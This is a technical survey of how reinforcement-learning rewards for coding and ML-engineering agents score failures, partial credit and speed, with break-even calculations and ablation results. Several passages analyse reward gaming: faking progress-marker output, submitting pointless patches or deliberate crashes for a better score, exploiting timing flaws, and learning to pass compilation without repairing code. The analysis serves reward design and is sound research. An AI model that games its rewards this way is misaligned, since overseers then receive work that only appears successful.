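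Later work mostly cites precedent for these values. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) adopts them from previous approaches. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, take them from CodeRL and PPOCoder, and Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *FALCON*, from CodeRL. None of these papers justifies the size of the gaps between the values. The main ablations of PPOCoder vary the reward components and the learning algorithm, and those of FALCON vary the base model and the system's memory of past errors, but neither set tests different penalties.

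Comparing the systems doesn't help either, because all four use the same penalties, so the differences in their results must come from something else. In Li, He and colleagues' table of APPS results, where every system uses the same size of CodeT5, PPOCoder solves 1.32% of problems at the first attempt, CodeRL 2.69%, RLTF 3.27% and FALCON 3.50%.

Two of the systems did add to the scale. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced a term that depends on the share of tests a program passes:

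$$R = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{pass}} + N_{\text{fail}}}$$

The formula gives −0.3 to a program that passes no tests and +1 to one that passes them all, filling the range between the last two values of the original scale. RLTF uses it as a separate term in the training loss and keeps the fixed −0.3, although a trainer could replace the fixed value with the formula. In RLTF, a program that passes nine tests out of ten therefore gets +0.87 from one term and −0.3 from the other. FALCON also uses the same formula alongside the fixed values.

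Li, He and colleagues also penalise errors by how common they have been:

$$R_{\text{negative}} = -\sum_{e} N_e \times P_e$$

Here $N_e$ reflects the errors of type $e$ on the current task, and $P_e$ is that type's share of the errors in the system's long-term record. If index errors make up 40% of the record, two new ones add 0.8 to the penalty. If memory errors make up 1%, a new one adds only 0.01. This directs training towards the mistakes the model makes most often, but it ignores how serious they are, so a rare failure that destroys the whole run adds almost nothing to the penalty. FALCON's ablation removes its short-term and long-term memory as whole units, so the effect of this term alone is unknown.

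### What the ranking gets right and wrong

The order of the four outcomes is easy to defend, because a program that doesn't compile can't pass any test, while one that crashes has at least compiled. A model that produces only compile errors probably has to learn to write code that compiles before it can learn anything else.

But the scale measures how far a program ran, which doesn't always match how close it is to correct. Le and colleagues note that one extra space can make a Python program invalid. That program would score −1, even though it may take only one keystroke to fix, while a program that runs but gives the wrong answer on every test would score −0.3.

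Slow programs are another exception. Le and colleagues show a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two factorials. Its logic is correct, but it computes both factorials in full and times out on very large inputs. They describe this as a runtime error, which earns −0.6 on their scale, while a program that quickly returned wrong answers would earn −0.3.

The penalty for a mistake can also depend on the programming language. Shojaee and colleagues observe that many mistakes which stop a C++ program from compiling appear in Python and Java only when the program runs. If a trainer applies the same four values to several languages, such a mistake could receive a penalty of 1.0 in C++ but 0.6 in Python or Java, just because the C++ compiler catches it earlier.

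### How the gaps put a price on risk

Even with the right order, the gaps between the values affect how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the agent can write a safe program that is certain to run and certain to fail a test, for a reward of −0.3. It could instead write an ambitious program that passes every test with probability $p$ and otherwise fails to compile. The ambitious program's average reward is

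$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

This is greater than −0.3 only if $p$ is above 0.35, so an ambitious program with a 30% chance of solving the task would earn less on average than one with no chance.

More generally, if success earns $s$, the safe failure earns $f$ and the ambitious program's failure earns $c$, the ambitious program is worth trying when

$$p > \frac{f-c}{s-c}$$

The threshold varies widely between scales:

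| Scale | Safe program earns | Ambitious program earns if it fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four values, compile error | −0.3 | −1 | Above 0.35 |
| Four values, runtime error | −0.3 | −0.6 | Above 0.19 |
| Share of tests in place of −0.3, safe program passes half | +0.35 | −1 | Above 0.68 |
| +1 for compiling, −1 otherwise | +1 | −1 | Never worth trying |
| 1 for passing every test, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 | Any chance above 0 |

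Credit for passing some tests raises the threshold because it makes the safe program more valuable. In the third row, the ambitious program needs about a two-in-three chance of complete success, even though the safe program never solves the task.

Training can have this effect even if the agent never works any of this out. Over many rollouts, the kind of program with the higher average reward tends to get the higher advantage, so the agent becomes more likely to write it.

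The same thing can happen when both approaches sometimes succeed. Let $p$, $r$ and $c$ now stand for the probabilities of a pass, a runtime error and a compile error, with failed tests making up the rest. The average reward under the four values is

$$-0.3 + 1.3p - 0.3r - 0.7c$$

Suppose two coding approaches never cause runtime errors. One always compiles and passes 30% of the time, for an average reward of +0.09. The other passes 40% of the time but fails to compile 20% of the time, for an average of +0.08. Training therefore slightly favours the approach that solves fewer tasks. With a pass/fail reward, their average rewards would be 0.3 and 0.4.

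A penalty of −1 for compile errors should discourage ambitious code less in an agent that can compile its work before submitting than in a model that gets one try. CodeRL's model writes a whole program before anything runs, so during training any unfamiliar construction carries some risk of a compile error. An agent that works over many turns can fix a compile error before it submits and keep the ambitious approach, so an error that remains in its final answer is more likely to be carelessness.

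The calculation shows what the scale encourages, but it doesn't show how models trained on it behaved. Le and colleagues' outcome counts show more passes and fewer compile errors, but not whether the model also stopped attempting programs that were hard to write and might have worked.

### Pass/fail or graded

With a pass/fail reward, the average reward is the share of tasks solved, so the trainer doesn't have to choose a penalty for each kind of failure. Pu and colleagues argue for this reward in their work on AppWorld, saying that any score for partial success is an imperfect proxy for the real goal and that training pulls the policy towards the proxy. To make groups with no successes rarer, they sample 32 rollouts of each task, while earlier work on the benchmark used eight or fewer.

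Pu and colleagues also retrained their agent with the fraction of tests passed as its reward. It completed 77.7% of the ordinary test tasks, compared with 79.5% under the pass/fail reward. They trained each version only once and call the difference "suggestive rather than established". The result is stronger evidence that the agent didn't need partial credit than that partial credit did harm.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* reports a broader comparison on contest-style problems, covering three models. Each run used 16 programs per problem and 768 training steps. All three models were trained with GRPO, and one was also trained with RLOO, a related method that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

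| Model and method | Solved with one program: pass/fail | Solved with one program: share of tests | Solved with 16 programs: pass/fail | Solved with 16 programs: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

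With one program per problem, three of the four comparisons are practically ties. With 16 programs per problem, only one of which has to be correct, models trained with the pass/fail reward score about two points higher in all four. The extra detail in the graded reward did not help these models solve more problems by the end of training.

The graded reward helped the first model learn faster at the start under GRPO, though much less under RLOO. One compromise is to start with the graded reward and switch to pass/fail later. With a switch after 256 steps, the model solved 40.6% of problems when allowed one program per problem and 57.8% when allowed 16, almost the same as when it was trained on pass/fail throughout.

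Neither experiment tests the CodeRL penalties directly. Both vary the credit for passing some of the tests, and in both a program that fails to compile gets the same zero as one that runs and fails every test. A direct test would change only the penalties for compile and runtime errors. The results do weaken the general argument that a more detailed reward must lead to a better model.

The case for graded penalties is stronger when success is rare. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ended up solving about 40% of its test problems, while CodeT5 began at about 2% on APPS. A trainer who starts with a weak model or very hard tasks is closer to CodeT5's position, and may need to rank failures before there are any successes to learn from. The alternative is to sample more rollouts, but that takes more computing time and can't help if the model never succeeds.

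The survey by Masud and colleagues recommends basing the reward on execution wherever possible and filling the gaps with other signals that agree with the final test results. This allows both pass/fail rewards and partial credit, and recent systems differ. Amazon's system is pass/fail, the C and C++ repair agent gets half credit for compiling, and other recent projects, including Xiaomi's MiMo, use the share of tests passed.

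### A small penalty for leaving nothing to test

Pu and colleagues themselves don't use a pure pass/fail reward when they train a 9-billion-parameter model on repository repair. A patch gets 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails them. A patch that doesn't apply gets −0.2, the same penalty as the crashes, timeouts and missing patches mentioned earlier.

They use the −0.2 penalty to separate an agent that "produced nothing to test" from one that produced a wrong patch, without giving partial credit for what the patch contains. Unlike in CodeRL, a patch with a syntax error earns 0 if it applies to the repository and then fails the tests, the same as any other wrong patch.

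The −0.2 penalty for running out of time discourages risk less than CodeRL's compile penalty does. An agent near its time limit might have a patch that is certain to fail. It could submit that patch for a reward of 0, or keep working with probability $p$ of finding the right repair and earning 1, and otherwise run out of time. Continuing is worthwhile if $p$ is above 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

The penalty also gives the agent a reason to submit a patch. This can be useful, since about a quarter of the unsubmitted patches that Song, Huang and colleagues graded were correct. But an agent that doesn't know how to fix the fault also gains 0.2 by submitting a pointless edit that applies cleanly, whereas it would gain nothing under a plain pass/fail reward.

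Training raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues the model resolved from 31.3% to 47.9%, under the same limits on turns and text. Pu and colleagues report no run with 0 in place of the −0.2 penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty contributed to that gain. Their AppWorld runs cannot serve as the comparison because they also differed in group size and in the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

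## Scoring a failure beside a measured result such as accuracy or speed

CodeRL and the systems that followed it gave success a single value, +1, and set their penalties below it. A trainer can't do that when success is itself a measurement. An agent that builds machine-learning models might be scored on accuracy for one task, where values run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The next task might use log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions and has no upper limit, and where lower is better. An agent that speeds up existing code is scored on a ratio of running times. The trainer needs one rule for scoring a crash on all of these scales.

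A failure should score lower than any valid result, because otherwise the agent can gain by crashing. But if it scores too low, avoiding failures matters more than any difference between a good result and a mediocre one. The break-even calculation for fixed penalties carries over to this case. If a change would raise a program's score from $v$ to $v + g$, but has a probability $q$ of breaking it and leaving a score of $F$, the change is worth trying only if

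$$q < \frac{g}{v + g - F}$$

For a change that would take accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, the result depends heavily on $F$:

| Score for a failure | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% |
| −1 | 2.7% |
| −10 | 0.46% |

Even a failure value of zero discourages risk here, because a crash forfeits the 0.80 that the agent already had.

### Scoring the change in the metric

Liu and colleagues avoid that particular loss by scoring each action on how much it changes the metric. Their agent, ML-Agent, starts from a working script and improves it step by step. Each action earns

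$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{invalid action, or an error} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{valid action that edits nothing, or resource exhaustion} \\[4pt] \dfrac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}} & \text{edit that runs successfully} \end{cases}$$

Here $m_{\text{init}}$ is the score of the starting script and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best score a human can achieve. Dividing the change in score by the gap between them puts different metrics on a common scale and makes the reward for an improvement positive, whether the metric should rise or fall. If the starting script has a loss of 1.0 and the best human loss is 0.3, the gap is −0.7. An edit that lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.66 changes it by −0.14, which gives a reward of −0.14 / −0.7 = +0.2.

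When no step fails, the rewards over a whole run add up to the share of the gap that the agent has closed, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the script and then repairing it. An error subtracts 1 from the total, which is as much as the agent would earn by improving from the starting script's score to the best human score.

A reward of −1 for an error is large compared with the reward for a small improvement. On a task with a baseline accuracy of 0.5 and a best of 0.9, an edit that adds 0.02 to accuracy earns 0.05, while a harmless action such as listing the files earns 0. The edit has the higher average reward only if its chance of causing an error is below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. For an edit that adds 0.05, the limit is about 11.1%. The limit also depends on the task. If the baseline were 0.85 and the best 0.95, adding 0.02 would earn 0.2, and the limit would be about 16.7%.

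In practice, an agent that breaks its script can usually go back to the previous version, so a bug usually wastes only a step and some computing time. But ML-Agent's training cannot give credit for a repair. Machine-learning experiments are slow, so Liu and colleagues don't run whole rollouts during reinforcement learning. They take a situation recorded from another agent's work, let the model choose a single action and score that action alone. A bug therefore receives the full −1 even if the agent would have fixed it on the next turn.

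The formula also fails to score errors below all valid results, because the reward for an edit that runs has no lower limit. On the task with a baseline of 0.5 and a best of 0.9, an edit that lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.3 earns −1.25, which is worse than a crash. The gap can be much larger with log loss. If the baseline loss is 1.0 and the best is 0.3, an edit that makes training diverge and raises the loss from 0.5 to 20 earns about −28. The agent would earn more by adding a line that raises an exception whenever the result looks bad.

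Running out of memory earns 0, which is more than any edit that lowers accuracy earns. Taking accuracy from 0.80 to 0.79, for instance, earns −0.025. Liu and colleagues chose the zero to recognise constraints outside the agent's control, but the agent often controls how much memory its code needs, and the zero encourages it to risk running out. For example, one edit might be certain to add 0.02 to accuracy, for a reward of 0.05, while another uses a larger model that would add 0.08, for a reward of 0.2, but has a 60% chance of running out of memory. The larger model is the better choice because its average reward is 0.08. If memory failures scored −1 like other errors, its average would be −0.52.

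### What the ML-Agent ablations show

Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on nine machine-learning tasks. They first had it imitate 10,000 runs by an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, then applied PPO to 10,000 situations from those runs. They tested it on three of the training tasks and on ten new ones from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle data-science competitions. They measured the percentage improvement over the starting script, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

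The full system improved the scripts by 18.01% on the training tasks and 15.91% on the new ones. Without the reward module, the improvement on training tasks fell to 9.77%, and the scripts for new tasks became 1.65% worse. The reward therefore seems to matter a good deal for generalisation, but the initial imitation stage mattered too, since removing it made the scripts for new tasks 6.20% worse.

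A second set of ablations changed one part of the reward at a time. One replaced the scaled change in the metric with a binary reward. Another removed the format term, which keeps the agent's output executable by the environment. The last removed the neutral reward of zero for resource exhaustion and similar cases. The table gives the percentage improvement on each of the eight tasks reported, and their average is in the last row.

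| Task | Full reward | Binary metric term | No format term | No neutral zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 33.80 | 17.58 | 10.98 | 13.56 |
| House prices | 6.77 | 3.94 | 6.17 | 6.64 |
| Student essays | 13.47 | 7.79 | 8.34 | 7.67 |
| Leaf classification | 13.87 | 4.75 | −30.25 | 8.50 |
| Insult detection | 1.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Patent phrases | 12.96 | 6.40 | 6.27 | 8.67 |
| Tabular data | 0.20 | −24.96 | −12.54 | −0.48 |
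| Whale identification | 72.89 | 23.24 | 2.84 | 28.06 |
| Mean | 19.46 | 4.88 | −1.02 | 9.15 |

The full reward did best on all eight tasks. The whale task accounts for almost half of its total, but the four versions rank in the same order without that task.

When Liu and colleagues removed the neutral zero, the improvement fell from 33.80% to 13.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.89% to 28.06% on whale identification, and the average more than halved. These drops don't fit their description of the effect as minimal, which they explain by saying that the cases it applies to are rare. Either resource failures were common enough to matter or training runs vary so much that differences of this size can arise by chance. The table gives no measure of spread for the reduced versions, but the full version's spread across attempts was about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on whale identification.

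The text and the table also differ on the format term. The text gives the drop on CIFAR-10 as 11.75%, while the table shows almost 23 points. The general finding that the agent did better with all three parts is safer to rely on than the size of any one effect. None of the ablations replaced the −1 with another number, so they don't show whether a milder penalty for errors would have made the agent take more risks and perform better.

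### Keeping every failure below every valid result

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, guarantee the order that ML-Agent's formula does not. They train Qwen3.5-4B on 22 MLE-bench tasks. The model writes a complete script, which runs in a sandbox with 16 GB of memory and, for most tasks, a 600-second time limit. An attempt is valid only if the script finishes in time and produces a prediction file that the competition's grader accepts.

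They first put valid results on a bounded scale. On 15 of the tasks the metric is bounded and higher is better, so they use it directly. On the other seven, which have metrics such as log loss, they use the submission's position on the competition leaderboard:

$$s = \frac{\text{entries beaten} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{entries tied}}{\text{all entries on the leaderboard}}$$

A submission that beats 640 of 1,000 entries and ties with 20 earns 0.65. A diverged model with a loss of 20 earns 0 at worst, whereas ML-Agent's formula could give it −28. An invalid submission scores −10, well below any score a valid submission can earn.

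A tiny improvement in loss can raise a percentile reward a lot where many competitors have nearly the same score, while the same improvement may not raise it at all in a sparse part of the leaderboard. Two submissions that lose to every entry both get 0, even if one is much closer to being useful, so the reward can't guide an agent that starts at the bottom. Percentile rewards also need a leaderboard, which most programming tasks don't have.

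Time makes the ordering harder to keep. Tian and Yang want the agent to earn as much as possible per second, so they charge each script for its running time. If $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of the reward per second that the best current scripts earn, a valid script that scores $s$ in $\delta$ seconds receives

$$s - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

Suppose the best scripts score 0.5 in five seconds, so $\hat\rho$ is 0.1 per second. Such a script receives a reward of 0, and most genuine attempts receive less. For example, a script that scores 0.8 after 200 seconds receives −19.2. If a crash scored 0 with the same deduction for running time, a script that failed on its first line after a tenth of a second would receive −0.01, which is more than nearly every genuine attempt would receive.

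Adding the −10 is not enough to prevent this. The instant crash would then receive −10.01, which is still better than −19.2. Tian and Yang therefore also charge every failure for the full time limit, however quickly it happened:

$$-10 - \hat\rho\,\delta_{\max}$$

With a 600-second limit, the crash now receives −70. A valid script can't run past the limit or score below 0 on the 0-to-1 scale, so its reward is always at least 10 points higher than that of any failure.

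### How far below is far enough

Guaranteeing that every failure scores below every valid script makes an agent more cautious. Tian and Yang's baseline reward, which omits the time charge, gives a valid script its score and a failure −10. Under this reward, an agent that could raise its score from 0.80 to 0.85 should not try if the risk of failure exceeds 0.46% (last row of the first table). In GRPO, such an extreme value would also distort the scores of the other rollouts in the group.

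Tian and Yang partly offset this by keeping a store of the best earlier solutions and giving an extra 0.5 to a valid script that beats all of them. If going from 0.80 to 0.85 sets a record, the agent can accept a failure risk of up to 4.8%, about ten times the limit without the bonus. Small improvements that set no record are still hardly worth any risk.

Tian and Yang report that penalizing time improved performance over the baseline by 19.2% on average within a fixed time budget, after discarding the tasks with the largest and smallest differences. Both versions used the −10, so the comparison doesn't show whether −10 is a good choice.

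In a second experiment, they chose a failure value much closer to the valid scores. The task is to train a small language model, on eight processors, to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The baseline version of the reward depends on the running time $\delta$, the final loss $L$ and a time limit of 1,500 seconds:

| Outcome | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | $-\delta + 20{,}000 \times \min(3.28 - L,\ 0.03)$ | −1,500 to 600 |
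| Runs but misses the target | $-1{,}500 - 20{,}000 \times \min(L - 3.28,\ 0.03)$ | −2,100 to −1,500 |
| Invalid | −3,000 | −3,000 |

The cap of 0.03 keeps every valid run ranked above a crash. Without it, a valid run with a loss of 3.38 would earn −3,500 and rank below a crash. With it, no valid run can earn less than −2,100, so the failure value can stay fairly close to that figure. Suppose the agent has a script that just reaches the target in 1,000 seconds, and a possible change would cut the time to 800. The change is worthwhile if the risk of an invalid run is below about 9.1%.

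In this experiment, a script that hits the time limit can still count as valid if it has already printed genuine validation losses. Tian and Yang score the loss it reached and penalize it for the time it used. On MLE-bench, a script that hits the limit is a failure. The difference is reasonable because a half-trained language model has a measurable loss, while a grader can't score a script that never wrote its predictions. When a program reports intermediate results, a trainer can use them to score some timeouts instead of choosing an arbitrary value.

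### Crashed trials in hyperparameter search

This problem arose in automated hyperparameter search before it arose in coding agents. A search program picks settings such as the learning rate and batch size, trains a model with them and uses the result to choose the next settings. Some trials run out of memory or crash, and the program still has to record a value for them. SMAC, a widely used open-source search program, has a "crash cost" setting for the cost it records when a trial crashes.

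Many of these programs use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and predicts how well untried settings will do. Giving crashes an extreme score can distort those predictions. Suppose batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 give accuracies of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86, and a batch size of 256 runs out of memory. If the program scores the crash as −10, a smooth model may predict terrible results for 160 and 192, even though one of those might be the best setting that fits in memory.

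A milder choice is to record the worst valid result seen so far, here 0.80. This steers the search away from 256 without recording a value far outside the range of the data. Because the value comes from measured results, the user does not have to pick a new number for each task. Another approach uses two models, one that predicts whether a trial will fail and one that predicts its score if it succeeds. The search can then weigh both predictions without assigning a score to a crash.

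A trainer could apply the first idea by scoring each failure slightly below the lowest valid score seen on the same task. Failures would then rank last without falling far below the valid results. The second idea is harder to transfer because PPO and GRPO need a number for every rollout they learn from. A search also needs only one good setting, so its crashes stop mattering once it finds one, whereas training a policy changes how often the agent will crash on later tasks.

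### Adding terms for compiling, correctness and speed

Rewards for fast code often avoid negative values altogether by adding a bonus for each stage that a program completes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, use such a reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles and another 1.0 if its output matches that of a reference program. A correct kernel that is $s$ times as fast as the program it replaces also earns

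$$\min\left(0.375 \times (\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right) \qquad \text{for } s \ge 1$$

The total runs from 0 to 2.9:

| Outcome | Compile | Correct | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compiles, wrong output | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correct, same speed | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Correct, 1.1 times as fast | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 1.407 |
| Correct, twice as fast | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 1.775 |
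| Correct, 4 times as fast | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Correct, 8 times as fast | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Every failure ranks below every correct kernel, and no penalty needs tuning to the speed scale. The restriction to speedups of at least 1 is necessary because squaring the logarithm removes its sign. Without the restriction, a kernel that ran at half speed would earn the same 0.375 as one that ran twice as fast.

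Squaring also means that small speedups earn almost no reward. A timing error of a few per cent around the original speed therefore barely changes the reward, but the agent is also discouraged from risking a correct kernel for a modest gain. Suppose it has a correct kernel at the original speed, and any failed attempt to improve it would still compile but give wrong output. Trying for a kernel 1.1 times as fast is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. The threshold falls to 73% for a kernel twice as fast and 40% for one four times as fast. The reward therefore favours ambitious rewrites over careful tuning, at least until the kernel reaches four times the original speed.

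Speedups above the cap earn no extra reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe the cap as a guard against faulty measurements and write that typical speedups during training are well below it. But four of the five kernels they present as case studies exceed it, with speedups of 4.22, 5.18, 6.79 and 9.13, and all four receive the same speed bonus. A higher cap would distinguish them, but it would also increase the possible reward for a single timing error or a kernel that exploits a flaw in the timing.

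A failure that scores zero can still be expensive when the agent has several turns. For kernels written in Triton, a Python-based language, the agent gets three attempts and sees the errors after each one. The rewards add up with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36. In one of the case studies, the first attempt failed to compile, the second compiled but gave wrong output, and the third was correct and 9.13 times as fast. Its total is

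$$0 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.36 \times 2.9 \approx 1.28$$

An agent that wrote a correct kernel with no speedup on its first attempt would already have a reward of 1.4. The weights encourage early success, but an agent that fails twice before writing an excellent kernel can receive a lower reward than one that writes a mediocre kernel immediately. A trainer who cared only about the final kernel could score the best attempt instead.

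Liu, Huang and colleagues give the 0.4 for compiling because correct results were rare at the start, which is also why the C and C++ repair agent gets half credit. With a 6% success rate and a pass/fail reward, about 61% of groups of eight would contain only failures. Reinforcement learning raised the share of kernels the model got right within three attempts from 10.3% to 33.2% on TritonBench-G, a set of 184 Triton tasks. The average speedup of the correct kernels rose from 1.19 to 1.46, though the averages cover different kernels. These gains reflect the whole training procedure. When trained on single attempts instead of sequences of three, the model got 20.1% right in the same three-attempt test, so training on repeated attempts explains a good part of the improvement in correctness.

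The sensitivity analysis of the reward is qualitative and gives no benchmark scores for the settings it compares. It rates the compile credit as highly important because the credit raised the usable share of the training signal from near zero to about 44%. The size of the credit mattered less: the model learned with either 0.4 or 0.2, though 0.4 gave it more to learn from early on. The speed cap had little effect except late in training, when it limited the influence of noisy measurements of more than 15 times the original speed. The analysis therefore supports having some credit for compiling more strongly than it supports a credit of 0.4 or a cap that takes effect at a fourfold speedup.

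## Partial credit for programs that fail late

Credit for compiling separates only the earliest failures from the rest, so it helps little when most of the work comes after the program starts. A machine-learning script must import its libraries, load the data, train a model, predict labels for the test set and save them where the grader will look. A script that does everything right except save its predictions to the correct path gets no score, and neither does one that misspells the name of a library. If both receive the same reward, training doesn't teach the agent to prefer the first, even though correcting one line would make it work.

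This is the sparse-reward problem, and it can affect which solution the agent settles on as well as slow training down. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) describes a task of picking out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. Small models often fail to load training data correctly, and a reward based only on the final score gives no credit for getting closer. The agent settled on a method that needed no training data or machine learning. It coded the competition's measure of word overlap and searched each test tweet for the best phrase.

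### Inserting progress markers

Yang and colleagues' remedy is environment instrumentation, which makes a program report how far it got. It works in four steps:

1. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-3B, writes a short plan and a complete script in a single response.
2. A second copy of the same model, whose parameters never change, adds print statements to the script. Its prompt lists seven markers, from "imported packages" and "loaded data" to "predicted test labels". It must place each marker after the operation it reports and leave the rest of the code alone.
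3. The sandbox runs the altered script. If the script crashes, only the markers before the crash appear in the output.
4. The training program searches the output for the markers. A script without a valid submission earns −10 plus 0.1 for each marker found, while a valid submission earns its real score from the competition's grader.

A script that fails on its first import therefore earns −10, one that crashes while loading the data earns −9.9, and one that prints all seven markers but saves its predictions to the wrong path earns −9.3.

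The second copy has to stay frozen because the reward depends on what it writes. If training updated it too, it would learn to add markers for steps that the script never performed.

Even with the copy frozen, the agent could earn false credit by making its own code print "trained model", because the search covers everything the script prints. It could learn the wording from its training prompts, half of which ask it to improve an earlier solution and include that solution's output. Yang and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and it could raise a failing script's reward by at most 0.7. A trainer could prevent it by attaching a random code to each marker and removing the markers before the agent reads the output.

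Two of the markers report training and test loss, and the copy adds them only if the script computes those losses. A script that computes neither can print at most five markers, so it earns −9.5 if it fails on its last line, while a script with all seven markers earns −9.3 for the same mistake. The training program should count each marker only once, because a loss printed in each of 100 rounds of training would otherwise add 10 points and cancel the whole penalty for failing.

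The copy can also make mistakes. It has to reproduce the entire script, and if it drops a line, the agent's working program may crash. Yang and colleagues give no error rate for this step. Running the original script whenever the altered one fails would catch such cases, but would take some extra computing time.

### Results on twelve tasks

Yang and colleagues used PPO to train a separate agent for each of 12 MLE-bench tasks. Training took one to three days per task on eight GPUs. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and with three much larger models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The untrained models worked through a scaffold, a program that prompts a model repeatedly and keeps its best solution.

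| Task | Better score | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Best of the three larger models | Qwen2.5-3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult detection | Higher | 0.870 | No valid submission | 0.895 |
| Essay scoring | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Tweet phrases | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Tabular data, May 2022 | Higher | 0.787 | 0.939 | 0.913 |
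| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Patent phrases | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Plant disease images | Higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Leaf classification | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Conductor properties | Lower | 0.178 | 0.072 | 0.059 |
| Author identification | Lower | 0.596 | 0.487 | 0.404 |
| Chatbot preferences | Lower | 11.48 | 1.269 | 1.081 |

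Training improved the small model on every task. Yang and colleagues say it did best on eight tasks, but in the table it beats all three larger models on only seven. They report that it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. Each score for the trained model is the best of 128 attempts as judged by the competition's grader, so someone who could submit only one attempt should expect a worse result.

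These results don't isolate the effect of partial credit. The training also gave more weight to slow programs, to counter a drift towards fast ones, and used the prompts for improving earlier solutions. Those prompts alone raised performance by 8% on average.

An ablation on three example tasks comes closer. Yang and colleagues trained with and without instrumentation and plotted the average score of 128 attempts, counting each invalid submission as −10 and excluding the marker credit. Average scores rose faster with instrumentation and levelled off sooner. On the plant disease task, one run without instrumentation never produced a valid submission, and they saw this failure more often in such runs.

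Invalid submissions score −10, though, so the average mostly depends on how often the script works. If 80% of submissions are valid and score 0.6, the average is −1.52. Raising the valid share to 90% lifts it to −0.46, while raising the score of the valid ones to 0.9 lifts it only to −1.28. The ablation is therefore good evidence that partial credit helps the agent produce working scripts sooner, but not that the agent ends up building better models.

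The experiment also leaves out the hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid submission in 128 attempts, because they thought training could make no progress otherwise. Partial credit should help most when there are no successes to learn from, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is enough in those cases.

### A valid result below total failure

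For metrics where lower is better, Yang and colleagues flip the sign, so a log loss of 0.4 becomes a reward of −0.4. They expect real scores to lie roughly between −1 and 1, far above −10, but log loss has no upper limit. The untrained model's log loss of 11.48 on the chatbot task would become −11.48, lower than the reward for a script that fails to import a library. Any valid submission with a loss above 9.3 would earn less than a script that printed every marker and then failed to save its predictions.

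The task is to predict the probabilities of three outcomes. Giving each a probability of one third scores about 1.10, and the trained model's 1.081 is only slightly better. Because that guess is so simple, an agent can easily avoid scores that earn less than a crash. But an agent that started with confident wrong predictions would at first earn more by crashing.

Yang and colleagues also tried normalising the reward to a range of 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference. Such extreme losses may have been too rare in training to matter. The figure of 11.48 comes from the untrained model working in its scaffold, so it doesn't show how often such losses occurred during training. Bounding the score is still an easy precaution for a trainer who can't inspect every metric in advance.

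### Half credit for a patch that compiles

Markers measure progress by how much of the program ran. In code repair, progress can also mean meeting the first of two conditions. Li and colleagues, for example, give half credit for a patch that compiles. Their tasks come without tests, so they use another language model, Kimi-K2.5, to check whether a patch that compiles does the same job as a reference repair.

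They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 1,110 failed builds and evaluated it on 400 others. Before training, it made the right repair in 38.5% of the evaluation tasks. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Does not compile | Compiles, wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layered | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the compile-only reward, the share of patches that compiled rose sharply and then fell back. The share of correct repairs stagnated or slipped slightly, as one would expect if the agent was learning to eliminate compiler errors without repairing the program. Li and colleagues show these trends as curves and don't give final figures for this run. Under the layered reward, the share of correct repairs rose steadily.

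The comparison between layered and binary rewards is less clear. The layered run made correct repairs on 192 of 400 tasks (48.0%), and the binary run on 190 (47.5%). Sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points for each figure, so the half-point gap is no evidence that either reward is better.

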